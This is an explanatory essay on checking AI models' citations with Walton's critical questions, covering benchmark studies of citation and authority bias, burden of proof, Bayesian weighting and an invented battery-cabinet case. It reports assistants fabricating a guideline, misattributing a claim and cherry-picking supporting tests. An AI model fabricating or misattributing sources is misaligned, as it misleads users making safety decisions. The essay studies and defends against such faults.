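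*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. One model writes eight candidate questions, four of them with Walton's schemes in the prompt, and a second model picks the best three. GPT-4o did both jobs in the winning entry. In a trial with smaller models, 59.3% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random choice and 93.5% for a perfect one. Part of the gap between the second model's choices and perfect ones comes from the scoring, because questions that matched no reference didn't count as useful and a perfect chooser could avoid them. Even so, useful questions were usually available, and the second model was only slightly better than chance at picking them.

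For a safety check, the checker should go through Walton's whole list rather than let a model decide which questions to ask. The checker should use a model to adapt the wording and suggest extra questions.

### A model that questions its own reasoning

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, have a model both ask and answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model plans its answer as a series of premises and conclusions, without giving the answer yet.
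2. It answers eight questions about the plan, such as "Are the premises supported by evidence or accepted facts?" and "Is the conclusion logically derived from the premises?"
3. If at least seven answers are positive, it continues. Otherwise it makes a new plan. After five failed attempts the pass mark drops to five, and after ten attempts the model continues regardless.
4. It follows the plan to write the final answer.

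The questions come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's general model of argument, not from Walton's scheme for expert opinion. The researchers tried the procedure with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the reasoning and mathematics questions in MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots. They report that the procedure did better than both ordinary prompting and the instruction "Let's think step by step", and that the critical questions contributed to the gain.

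In one example, Llama 3.1 70B was told that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and was asked whether bananas cost more than both. It first answered "false", but got it right with the procedure. The puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can find the mistake by going over its own reasoning. But a model can't find out whether the Calder Fire Institute's guideline exists by rereading the cabinet answer.

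The pass mark makes this worse. Even if the guideline is invented, the assistant's plan can have clear premises and a conclusion that follows from them. If only the question about evidence exposes the problem, the plan gets seven positive answers out of eight and passes.

Repeated attempts also help a bad plan through. Suppose every new plan relies on the same invented guideline, and the model gives each question a positive answer 80% of the time. The chance of at least seven positive answers is

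8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 + 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.50

If each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a plan that passes, the chance that at least one plan passes in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.50⁵, or about 97%. A score out of eight may suit puzzles, but a safety check should treat a source that nobody can find as a problem even if the answers to the other questions are satisfactory.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models put such questions to the user instead of settling them internally. In the prototype, a chatbot plays four characters who question the user's assumptions, rebut arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. The paper gives sample conversations but no measurements, so it isn't known whether people reason better with the chatbot. Asking the user does suit questions that only the user can answer. For example, the assistant can ask the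 manager to measure the gap under the storeroom door, which it can't do itself.

### Asking a model about its own references

A model without search can draw only on its training and the conversation. If it made up a guideline because the title resembled real ones, the title will still look plausible when the manager asks whether the guideline exists. The earlier answer may also make a "yes" more likely, because it treats the guideline as real.

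Tests give little reason to trust a model's answers when it cannot look up sources. Some references that a model repeated across Naser's three requests still had no confirmed match, and the models in Thelwall's test missed most of the retracted articles.

Models correct their own references much better when they can test web addresses with a tool or, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, compare the references with catalogue records. The studies of these two aids didn't measure whether a model that can't look anything up can pick out the made-up references in its own finished answer.

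If the manager has only the assistant, he can start a new conversation, leave out the earlier answer and ask what the Calder Fire Institute has published on battery cabinets. He has an extra reason to doubt the guideline if the new answer doesn't mention it, but even if it does, he still has to find the guideline itself.

### How a citation changes a model's judgment

A second model is not checking its own answer, but the citation can still affect its judgment. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) measures this effect with AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and half of them are true. Each claim appears both without a citation and with a real or fabricated one that gives an author, a venue such as a journal, and a year.

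Qwen3-8B received the correct label for each claim and judged whether the response was wrong. The table gives the error rates for true claims and the direction of the change for false ones.

| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation | False claims, when a fabricated citation is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | Fewer errors |
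| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues found that fabricated citations raised errors on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised these errors in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points, so fabrication can't fully explain the increase.

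The researchers attribute the errors to pressure from authority. But the invented source supports a true claim, so a model that simply deferred to it would have made fewer errors. For Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, a better explanation is that citations made them more likely to reject claims, whether true or false. These three models had the largest increases in errors on true claims and were the only ones that made fewer errors on false claims.

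With citations, Claude Haiku's error rate rose by 15.0 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones. On an even mix of the two, its error rate would be about 4 points higher than without citations, so it hasn't become better at telling true claims from false ones.

Some of the suspicion may be reasonable. Half the citations came from a different field than the claim, and these usually led to more errors. With legal claims, DeepSeek was wrong 7.0% of the time when the citation was also legal and 35.7% when it wasn't. A medical article is a strange source for a point of law, and someone asking Walton's field question would doubt it too. But the doubt should be about the citation, since the claim may still be true.

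AuthorityBench has several other weaknesses:

- Errors on true claims with fabricated citations were highest for general knowledge, at 35–77%. The "real" citations for those claims came from the other three fields and had nothing to do with them, so a comparison of real and fabricated citations means little there.
- The judging model can't check whether a cited source exists or supports the claim.
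- Four of the models answered only about 15,000 prompts, and none of the seven is a company's most capable model.
- Khurana and colleagues describe true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model. Their own figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek, which made more errors on false claims with no citation at all (42.2% and 19.4%).

A checker can reduce the effect by first asking the second model about the claim without the citation, then checking the citation separately. If the citation has to stay, its position matters. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two worst formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year did the least harm in six.

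### Famous journals and senior experts

In AuthorityBench, the journal's prestige made almost no difference to error rates, which varied by only 0.5–3.7 points across four levels of prestige. No model's error rate rose or fell steadily as prestige increased.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that the rank of the person endorsing an answer had a strong effect. They gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". Across the eight lines, a person of each of four ranks endorsed a right answer once and a wrong answer once.

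The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of medical questions. The model answered 54.3% of them correctly without an endorsement. The figures are changes in percentage points, and the last column averages the other two.

| Who endorses the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −7 |
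| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | −4 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +1 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | +1 |

The model answered 92.4% of questions correctly when the physician endorsed the right answer, but only 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A model whose answers depend this much on an expert's opinion can't independently check an expert's claim.

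Both studies can be correct, and the last column shows one reason. The physician had a large effect in each direction, but the two effects largely cancel out in the average. AuthorityBench's overall figures for prestige appear to combine true and false claims. If a famous journal made models more willing to accept both, errors would fall on true claims and rise on false ones, and the total would barely change. Separating the two kinds of claim would test this explanation.

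The studies also differ in how obvious the ranking is. The labels "first-year medical student" and "board-certified physician" are explicit, but a model has to know a journal's reputation from its name. The gap in authority is also smaller between journals, since even a minor one publishes the work of experts. Finally, an endorsement is a stronger prompt than a citation because it names the answer to choose.

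Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are just as vulnerable, but their experiment doesn't test this properly. They read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so the models never wrote out their reasoning. Without any endorsement, two of the four reasoning models scored only 26% and 28% on the medical questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the 11 models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

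The effect also varied between models. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on the same questions rose by 18.1 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, perhaps because the model treated a beginner's support as evidence against that answer.

The researchers weakened the effect by altering the models' internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between answers in a professor's style and answers in a high-school student's style, then subtracted the difference while the model answered the exam questions. Users of commercial models can't do this, but they can remove the expert's name and title before asking a model what the evidence shows.

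### Cost, errors and independence

The main drawback of a careful check is the time it takes a person. Suppose a research report contains 140 claim–citation pairs, and the content check takes ten minutes for each. One person would need about 23 hours. If only 12 of the pairs are safety-relevant, that person could check those 12 in two hours and leave the first pass over the rest to a model.

A model can save time even when it makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are faulty, and a second model flags 90% of the faulty ones and 25% of the sound ones. A person then reads the 38 flagged pairs instead of all 100, but misses two faulty ones. That may be acceptable for background claims, but the person should read every pair for safety-relevant claims.

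People make mistakes too, often because they don't check. Moderators and referees let most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues studied reach publication. People also disagree over matters of judgment, as the raters for CQs-Gen did. But they can get information a model can't, for example by phoning the fire institute, borrowing a printed standard or inspecting the storeroom.

A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

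*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of the faults (*p* = 0.2) and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If their misses are correlated at *r* = 0.5, they miss 12%. If they always miss the same faults, the second checker catches none that the first missed.

In Thelwall's retraction test, the best of three models recognised about 29 of the 161 retracted articles, and at least one of the three recognised 36. If their misses had been independent, that second figure would have been about 63. Models from different companies often learn from much of the same text, so a second model may share the first one's gaps. Search helps fill those gaps, but two models that use the same search engine may still miss the same page.

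Asking the same model again is easy, but its answers are the least independent. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier answer, but not of what the model learned in training. A person's answers are usually more independent, unless they come from the same assistant.

The table shows how far to trust each checker with each question. Here the same model has no search tool, the second model has one, and the person can also use a library and contact the source.

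| Question | Same model without lookup | Second model with lookup | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can suggest who the expert is | Can collect registrations and publications | Confirms identity and judges the record |
| Field | Can point out an obvious mismatch | Can do the same and find the expert's recent work | Decides, with a specialist's help for close cases |
| Opinion: existence check | Not reliable | Can confirm a source by finding it | Opens the record and decides whether a missing source is fabricated |
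| Opinion: content check | Only if someone supplies the text | Can find passages and flag likely mismatches | Reads the source for safety-relevant claims |
| Trustworthiness | Not reliable | Can find disclosures and funding | Judges how much a conflict of interest matters |
| Consistency | Not reliable | Can search for contrary sources, but will miss some | Repeats and extends the search |
| Backup evidence | Can compare conditions if someone supplies the text | Can also look for data and retractions | Checks the conditions, with a specialist to judge the methods |

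The entries for the second model assume that it quotes the relevant sentence with its page number, so the manager can confirm it quickly.

### Testing all six questions together

No experiment described here applies all six of Walton's questions to a model's citations and counts the faults each one catches. Researchers have tested the existence and content checks, mostly in separate studies with different models and subjects. CQs-Gen measures whether questions are useful, but not whether answering them exposes a bad source. Castagna and colleagues' procedure uses other questions, and they tested it on puzzles and mathematics. AuthorityBench measures how citations change a model's answers, not how well the model checks the citations.

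A direct test would start with answers whose faults the researchers already know. Some would contain fabricated sources, misattributed claims or cherry-picked support, and others would have no fault, so that the test also measures false alarms. Each kind of checker would answer all six questions without knowing which answers were faulty, and record which question exposed each fault it found.

With 100 examples of a fault, a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a question that usually exposes the fault from one that only sometimes hints at it, but not to rank two checkers that are almost equally good.

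Fabricated sources and misattributed claims are fairly easy to plant. Cherry-picked support is harder to plant, because researchers have to know which sources an answer left out. They could start from a published review with a full list of studies, as Al Kalbani and colleagues did with the Spanish plume, and give the checker an answer that cites only the studies on one side.

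## Reaching a verdict: burden of proof, weight and a worked case

A checker rarely gets a good answer to every question. The guideline may be missing, a test report may omit its funder, and the search for contrary evidence may have been short. To decide what to do about the claim, the checker needs to know how a missing answer affects an argument and how much a good answer strengthens it.

### When a question has no answer

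According to Walton, an argument from expert opinion lapses when someone asks one of the six questions, and stands again once the arguer answers it adequately. Each good answer also makes the argument stronger.

That rule turned out to be too simple. In 2001, Chris Reed, later one of Walton's co-authors, asked him whether an argument diagram could show the critical questions as statements. Walton replied that he couldn't see how, because some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others need evidence behind them. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, discuss both possibilities:

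- Asking is enough. The burden of proof moves to the arguer, and the conclusion stays suspended until an answer comes.
- The critic must bring evidence. Until then, the argument stands.

If asking a critical question were always enough, a critic could stop any argument just by saying "But is she honest?" But if the critic always needed evidence, an arguer could ignore a fair question that the critic couldn't investigate.

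Walton and Godden think the burden of proof depends largely on how the critic asks a question. Suppose someone argues for a plan, and the critic asks whether there are other ways to reach the goal. If the critic is simply requesting information, a brief reply such as "None that I can think of" is enough to restore the argument. A critic who thinks the reply is inadequate has to show why, for instance by naming another way. But if the critic's tone implies that there is another way, the critic is making a claim and has to defend it. The questioning ends when one side can't meet its burden.

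This rule works badly for a model's citations. If the building manager asks whether the Calder Fire Institute's guideline permits a cabinet without a fan, the assistant can reply "Yes, in the section on ventilation." Between people, that might be enough to restore the argument. But an assistant that made up the guideline could easily make up the section too. So a model's answer to the opinion question has to include the text itself or a place where the reader can find it.

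### How Carneades sorts the questions

Carneades, a computer model of argument, turns the critical questions into three types of premise, each with its own rule. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) presents this approach, and *Modeling critical questions as additional premises* (2011) briefly defines the types. An ordinary premise holds only if sufficient arguments support it. An assumption holds until someone questions it. An exception counts against the argument only once sufficient arguments support the exception.

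| Walton's question | Type in Carneades | If nobody asks | If somebody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Ordinary premise that E is an expert, plus an assumption that E is credible | The arguer must show that E is an expert | The arguer must also show that E is credible |
| Field | Ordinary premise | The arguer must support it | The same |
| Opinion | Ordinary premise | The arguer must support it | The same |
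| Trustworthiness | Exception | The argument stands | The critic must show that E is unreliable |
| Consistency | Exception | The argument stands | The critic must show that other experts disagree |
| Backup evidence | Assumption | The argument stands | The arguer must show that E had evidence |

A later version, which Walton reprints, drops the separate assumption about credibility.

Gordon and colleagues put the burden of proof on whichever side has better access to the evidence. A critic can show that an expert is unreliable by finding one lie, whereas the arguer can't easily prove that the expert has never lied. Walton illustrates this with two experts, Bob and Bill, who contradict each other. Their arguments cancel out until a critic shows that Bill has lied, and then only Bob's argument remains. If the critic had only asked whether Bill is honest, the two arguments would still cancel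 out.

The consistency question fits this pattern less well when the arguer is a model. If consistency is treated as an exception, the three favourable fire tests stand until the manager finds the unfavourable ones, so cherry-picked support succeeds whenever the reader doesn't search for contrary evidence. Gordon and colleagues call the choice of type a matter of policy that depends on the setting. For a safety-relevant claim, it would be better to treat consistency as an assumption that the checker always questions. The arguer can't prove that no expert disagrees, but can provide a record of a reasonable search.

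### Who has to show that the expert said it?

In Carneades, "E asserts A" is an ordinary premise, so the arguer must support it even if nobody objects. Gordon and colleagues compare this with a contract dispute under Dutch law. A plaintiff who claims that the defendant accepted an offer must produce some evidence of it before the defendant's silence counts as agreement.

There are practical reasons to put the burden on the user instead. Nobody has time to check every citation in a long answer, and most answers don't matter enough to justify it. Looking up a title can take less than a minute. If a model's citations are nearly always real, presuming they are saves effort and rarely misleads.

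This argument for putting the burden of proof on the user is reasonable when the question is whether a source exists, but not when it is whether the source supports the claim. In Jeong's test, models with search tools almost never cited a record that didn't exist. But Onweller and colleagues found unsupported claims far too often for users to safely presume that a cited source supports the claim. Models without search fabricate too many sources for users to presume even that a cited source exists.

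The user's burden is also much harder to meet. A model can write a convincing reference in a second, but trying to show that a document doesn't exist may take an afternoon of searching catalogues and writing emails, and may still end without settling the question. A reader who says nothing hasn't necessarily accepted the citation, because many never notice there is anything to question.

The principle of better access gives different results depending on whether the assistant has just retrieved the paper it cites. If it has, it can easily quote the paper. If it is answering from memory, it can't open any sources, and the manager, who can phone the institute, has better access.

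The law separates the burden of producing evidence from the burden of losing if the evidence isn't good enough, and the two can fall on different sides. The manager may have to look for the guideline's text because nobody else can. But if neither he nor the assistant produces it, the argument should fail, and he shouldn't have to prove the guideline fictitious before ignoring it. If he repeats the assistant's citation to his insurer, the burden of supporting it moves to him.

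### Mizrahi's case that expert opinion is weak

All this assumes that an expert's word is worth something once somebody has established it. Mizrahi, in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, restates his case that it isn't worth much:

1. Arguments from expert opinion are weak unless an expert's judgment that a claim is true makes the claim significantly more likely to be true.
2. Studies of expert performance show that it doesn't.
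3. So arguments from expert opinion are weak.

Mizrahi calls an argument weak if its premises give its conclusion little or no support. "Few Americans are billionaires, and Jeff Bezos is an American, so he is a billionaire" is weak, even though its premises and conclusion are true. Elsewhere, Mizrahi asks who would trust a thermometer that was right 55% of the time.

*Throwing The Baby Out With The Water* (Seidel 2014) replies that being an expert is different from being taken for one. Mizrahi had cited an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200–250 billion a year, but the FBI had no record of the data or method behind it. For Seidel, the example shows only that people wrongly treated the FBI as an authority on the subject. Mizrahi has since written that the example isn't part of his evidence.

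Seidel also considers defining an expert as someone who knows far more truths about a subject than most people do. This would make experts reliable by definition, but Seidel concedes that no evidence could then count against the claim that they are reliable, and Mizrahi objects for the same reason. The definition also wouldn't help a checker, who would still have to find out whether Oravec met it.

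Mizrahi's second premise has a gap, though. He argues that experts who do no better than novices do no better than chance, because a novice guesses and a guess is right half the time. That is true only when the question is yes-or-no and the novice knows nothing about it. With ten equally likely answers, a guess is right 10% of the time, and many novices know enough to do better than guess. An expert who only matches them could still do much better than chance.

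In *The Devil is in the Framework*, Makuła (2022) argues that the dispute is about words. Mizrahi counts a claim as "expert opinion" only if nobody knows whether it is true, there is no evidence for it, and other experts haven't agreed on it. Walton's scheme covers those cases and many others. Makuła takes an argument from expert opinion that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe and answers Walton's critical questions about it in two ways. In the first, the source is an unreliable paediatrician who said only that she wasn't sure whether the vaccines were safe for children, had no evidence, and contradicted other experts. In the second, the source is a reliable vaccinologist who has evidence and whose colleagues agree. Walton would call the first argument weak and the second strong. Makuła thinks Mizrahi would accept both verdicts but classify the second argument as an appeal to evidence and agreement.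 On this reading, Mizrahi's thesis that arguments from expert opinion are weak applies only to arguments that Walton would also call weak.

Makuła's translation goes slightly too far, because it turns a claim on which other experts haven't agreed into one that contradicts what they say, which is worse. There is also still a real disagreement about how much an expert's word adds when the reader can't see the evidence. The manager is in that position if an engineer tells him over the phone that the storeroom is fine.

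Mizrahi's objection has less force against most citations of studies, because he excludes claims that rest on evidence and notes that scientists normally establish results by experiment. It applies to a consultant's judgment that "this room should be safe" but not to Oravec's measurements.

### Lumer's missing link

In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, Lumer (2022) criticises the method behind all of Walton's schemes. Walton collected arguments that people commonly use, sorted the good from the bad and wrote out their standard forms. Lumer thinks a theory should start from the purpose of arguments, which is to lead people to justified beliefs, and then work out which arguments do that.

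By Lumer's standard, a good argument guarantees that its conclusion is true, close to true or probably true. Its premises must therefore be true and imply the conclusion, whether deductively, by probability or in some comparable way. The argument that a beam will hold because an expert engineer says so doesn't meet this standard, since nothing in the scheme connects her saying it with its being true. Lumer observes that Walton mostly leaves out premises that would make this connection, though they would be easy to add, and concludes that the schemes are neither effective nor truly justified.

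Walton's unstated rule, that experts are right unless an exception applies, would fill the gap. But stating the rule doesn't justify it, and Mizrahi complains that defenders of expert opinion simply assume it. Walton also replies, on practical grounds, that someone who has to decide will do better by provisionally accepting what experts say, and questioning it, than by ignoring them. That is a sensible policy for most fields, but whether it works depends on how often the experts in a given field are in fact right. Lumer's criticism therefore identifies a real omission. The six questions are still useful for finding faults, such as a guideline that doesn't exist, because that requires no theory of justification, but they don't show how much good answers should raise anyone's confidence.

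### Giving the answers a weight

*Designing Critical Questions for Argumentation Schemes* (2021) argues that critical questions should help people place an argument on a scale, and Walton assumes such a scale when he writes of arguments growing stronger. But he admits that Carneades does not solve the problem of accrual, which is how to combine several arguments for one conclusion.

One approach, from Grossi and Modgil's *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018), ranks arguments by how many others attack and defend them. If the case against a suspect depends on motive and opportunity, the suspect's innocence is better defended by replies to both points than by a reply to only one. The ranking is easy to compute because it needs no outside information about how strong each argument is. But it is unsuitable for citations, because three fire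 tests with the same flaw would count as three supporting arguments.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris and their colleagues use probability instead. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2016), which shares most of its title with Walton's book, translates his scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of several statements depend on one another. The expert's assertion is evidence for the claim, and its strength depends on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. The basic calculation is

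odds of A afterwards = odds of A before × P(E asserts A if A is true) / P(E asserts A if A is false)

Suppose an engineer would say "the beam will hold" about 90% of the beams that hold and 10% of those that don't. The ratio of those two rates is 9, so if the beam had a 50% chance of holding before she spoke, her word raises it to 90%. A salesman who would say it about 95% of the beams that hold and 90% of those that don't has a ratio of only 1.06, so his word raises the same 50% to about 51%. His word is weak evidence, even though he is usually right about beams that hold, because he says the same about most beams that don't.

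This supplies the link that Lumer finds missing, and it quantifies Mizrahi's complaint. An expert who is right 55% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, and raises the claim's probability from 50% to 55%. Eleven such experts who agreed independently would raise it to about 90%. Weak opinions can therefore add up, but only if they are independent, and experts who share training, data or a funder often aren't.

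In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing they found an appeal to an expert broadly matched the Bayesian model's predictions. This is evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't show that their estimates of experts were accurate. The main objection to the Bayesian approach is that nobody knows these probabilities for a particular engineer and a particular beam. Walton avoids this problem by treating his rule as neither deductive nor statistical, but then has little to offer when two good arguments conflict. A checker can use the calculation to see which facts matter most, while treating any exact result with suspicion.

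### An illustration with invented probabilities

Suppose a citation truly supports its claim with probability 0.55, which is within the range that Onweller and colleagues found. Suppose also that the claim is true with probability 0.9 when an expert says so and 0.5 otherwise. Before anyone checks the citation, the probability that the claim is true is

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.72

If the checker reads the source and finds that it supports the claim, the probability rises from 0.72 to 0.9, but if the source is irrelevant, it falls to 0.5. A check that can raise confidence must also be able to lower it, because the probability before the check is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

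A failed check may lower the claim's probability below 0.5 for two reasons. First, the source may contradict the claim. If a third of failed citations do so, and the claim has a probability of 0.1 in those cases and 0.5 in the rest, a checker who learns only that the citation failed should put the probability at about 0.37. (The probability before checking should then be 0.66, since 0.72 assumed that failed citations leave it at 0.5.) Second, an assistant that searched a well-studied subject and could offer only an irrelevant paper may have found nothing better because the claim is wrong.

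An inconclusive search has a smaller effect. If the checker can't find the source but thinks there is still a 15% chance that it exists and supports the claim, the probability that the claim is true is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.5, or 0.56.

The checker's mistakes also matter. Suppose a second model passes 95% of the citations that support their claims and 20% of those that don't. A citation that passes then has an 85% chance of supporting its claim, and the claim reaches 0.84 instead of 0.9.

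### The cabinet answer, source by source

The manager has now finished his checks. The table settles the details that earlier parts of this invented example left open.

| Question | Oravec's paper (a) | Calder guideline (b) | Three test reports (c, d, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Found, with a subtitle that the assistant left out | Not in the institute's complete catalogue, and the institute confirms that it never issued one | Found on the laboratories' websites |
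| Content check | Gas from one failed cell stayed too dilute to ignite with a 20 mm gap under the door, but a second failure brought it to the ignition limit within six minutes | No text to read | None of the three cabinets exploded |
| Expertise | An engineer with several papers on battery gas | Does not arise | Experienced fire laboratories |
| Field | Yes, for how gas spreads | Does not arise | Yes, for fire testing |
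| Trustworthiness | No conflict of interest found | Does not arise | Cabinet manufacturers paid for all three tests |
| Consistency | Agrees with tests in closed rooms | Does not arise | 15 of 20 published tests found a hazard, all of them in closed rooms |
| Backup evidence | Measurements in one storeroom, while the manager's door has a 4 mm gap | Does not arise | One cabinet per laboratory, each in an open hall |
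| Fault | Misattributed claim | Fabricated source | Cherry-picked support |
| Question that exposed it | Content check | Existence check | Consistency, with a hint from backup evidence |

Three of the assistant's sentences have no source of their own. The statement about healthy cells has no bearing on cells that fail. The advice to inspect the cabinet once a year is unsupported, so the manager should ask the manufacturer how often to do it. The third is the conclusion that the cabinet needs no extra ventilation, and every argument the assistant gave for it has failed.

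The manager also has evidence against that conclusion. Oravec's second result and the fifteen closed-room tests suggest that gas can build up dangerously in a room like his. He therefore shouldn't rely on this answer to install the cabinet without a fan. This verdict is defeasible, like the argument, so he should reopen the question if an engineer later shows that the cabinet vents its gas outdoors.

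### "Unsupported" and "false"

A claim is unsupported when the arguments offered for it have failed, but calling it false requires evidence against the claim itself. Walton uses Pollock's terms for the evidence behind each verdict. An undercutter breaks the connection between a reason and a conclusion, and a rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion false. In the Bayesian calculation, a complete undercutter returns the claim to the probability it had before the expert spoke, while a rebutter lowers it below that.

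The cabinet answer contains both. "The Calder Fire Institute's guideline permits this" is false, because the institute never issued the guideline. "A cabinet can go indoors without mechanical ventilation" is only unsupported by that citation, and somebody else's guideline might support it. The evidence against it comes from the closed-room tests.

Walton's main example is a marble statue of a young man that the Getty Museum bought in 1985 for seven million dollars as an ancient Greek work. A letter about its history, dated 1952, carried a postcode that didn't exist until 1972. The geologist Stanley Margolis argued that the changes in the statue's surface must have taken centuries, so no forger could have made it. In the 1990s, the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Her result undercut Margolis's argument without showing that the statue was a forgery.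 The letter didn't settle the matter either, since a dealer might attach false papers to a genuine statue. The museum's label reads "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

Confusing the two verdicts can cause harm. If a checker calls a painkiller dose "false" because the cited guideline doesn't exist, a patient may stop taking a correct dose. If the checker reads studies that contradict the dose but reports only "citation not found", the patient may miss the warning. A useful report therefore lists the result of the citation check separately from what other evidence shows about the claim.

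### How far to check

The same evidence can be good enough for one decision and too weak for another. Walton lists four standards of proof in Carneades. The lowest requires one usable argument for the claim. The second requires the best argument for the claim to outweigh the best one against it. The third, "clear and convincing" evidence, also requires the supporting argument to be strong in itself and to win by a clear margin. The fourth, proof "beyond reasonable doubt", also requires the best opposing argument to be weak. The user of Carneades sets the exact thresholds.

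Possible harm is a sensible basis for choosing them. Let *S* be what the manager saves by leaving out the fan, *L* the loss he should expect if the claim is false and he acts on it, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Leaving out the fan makes sense only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *S*, which means *p* > 1 − *S*/*L*

Suppose the fan costs $2,000, and going without it when the cabinet needs one brings a 1% chance of an explosion costing $5 million, so *L* is $50,000. The manager then needs *p* to be above 0.96 to justify going without the fan. Even after a passed check, *p* is only 0.9, which leaves an expected loss of $5,000, more than the price of the fan.

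With the illustration's probabilities of 0.72 for an unchecked claim, 0.9 after a pass and 0.5 after a failure, the depth of checking grows as follows:

| Expected loss if the claim is false | Probability needed | How far to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the saving | 0.33 | No check needed, since even a failure leaves the claim at 0.5 |
| 5 times the saving | 0.80 | Existence and content, because a pass or a failure decides the matter |
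| 25 times the saving | 0.96 | All six questions, then evidence beyond the cited expert |

Real cases won't supply such exact figures, and many people would refuse to put a price on a death, but rough estimates are often enough. If being wrong could kill someone and the precaution is only a small burden, no single citation should be enough to drop the precaution, however well it holds up when checked. When the precaution is itself dangerous, as with withholding a medicine, the checker has to weigh the harm it could do against the harm it could prevent, and can't assume that keeping things as they are is the safe choice.
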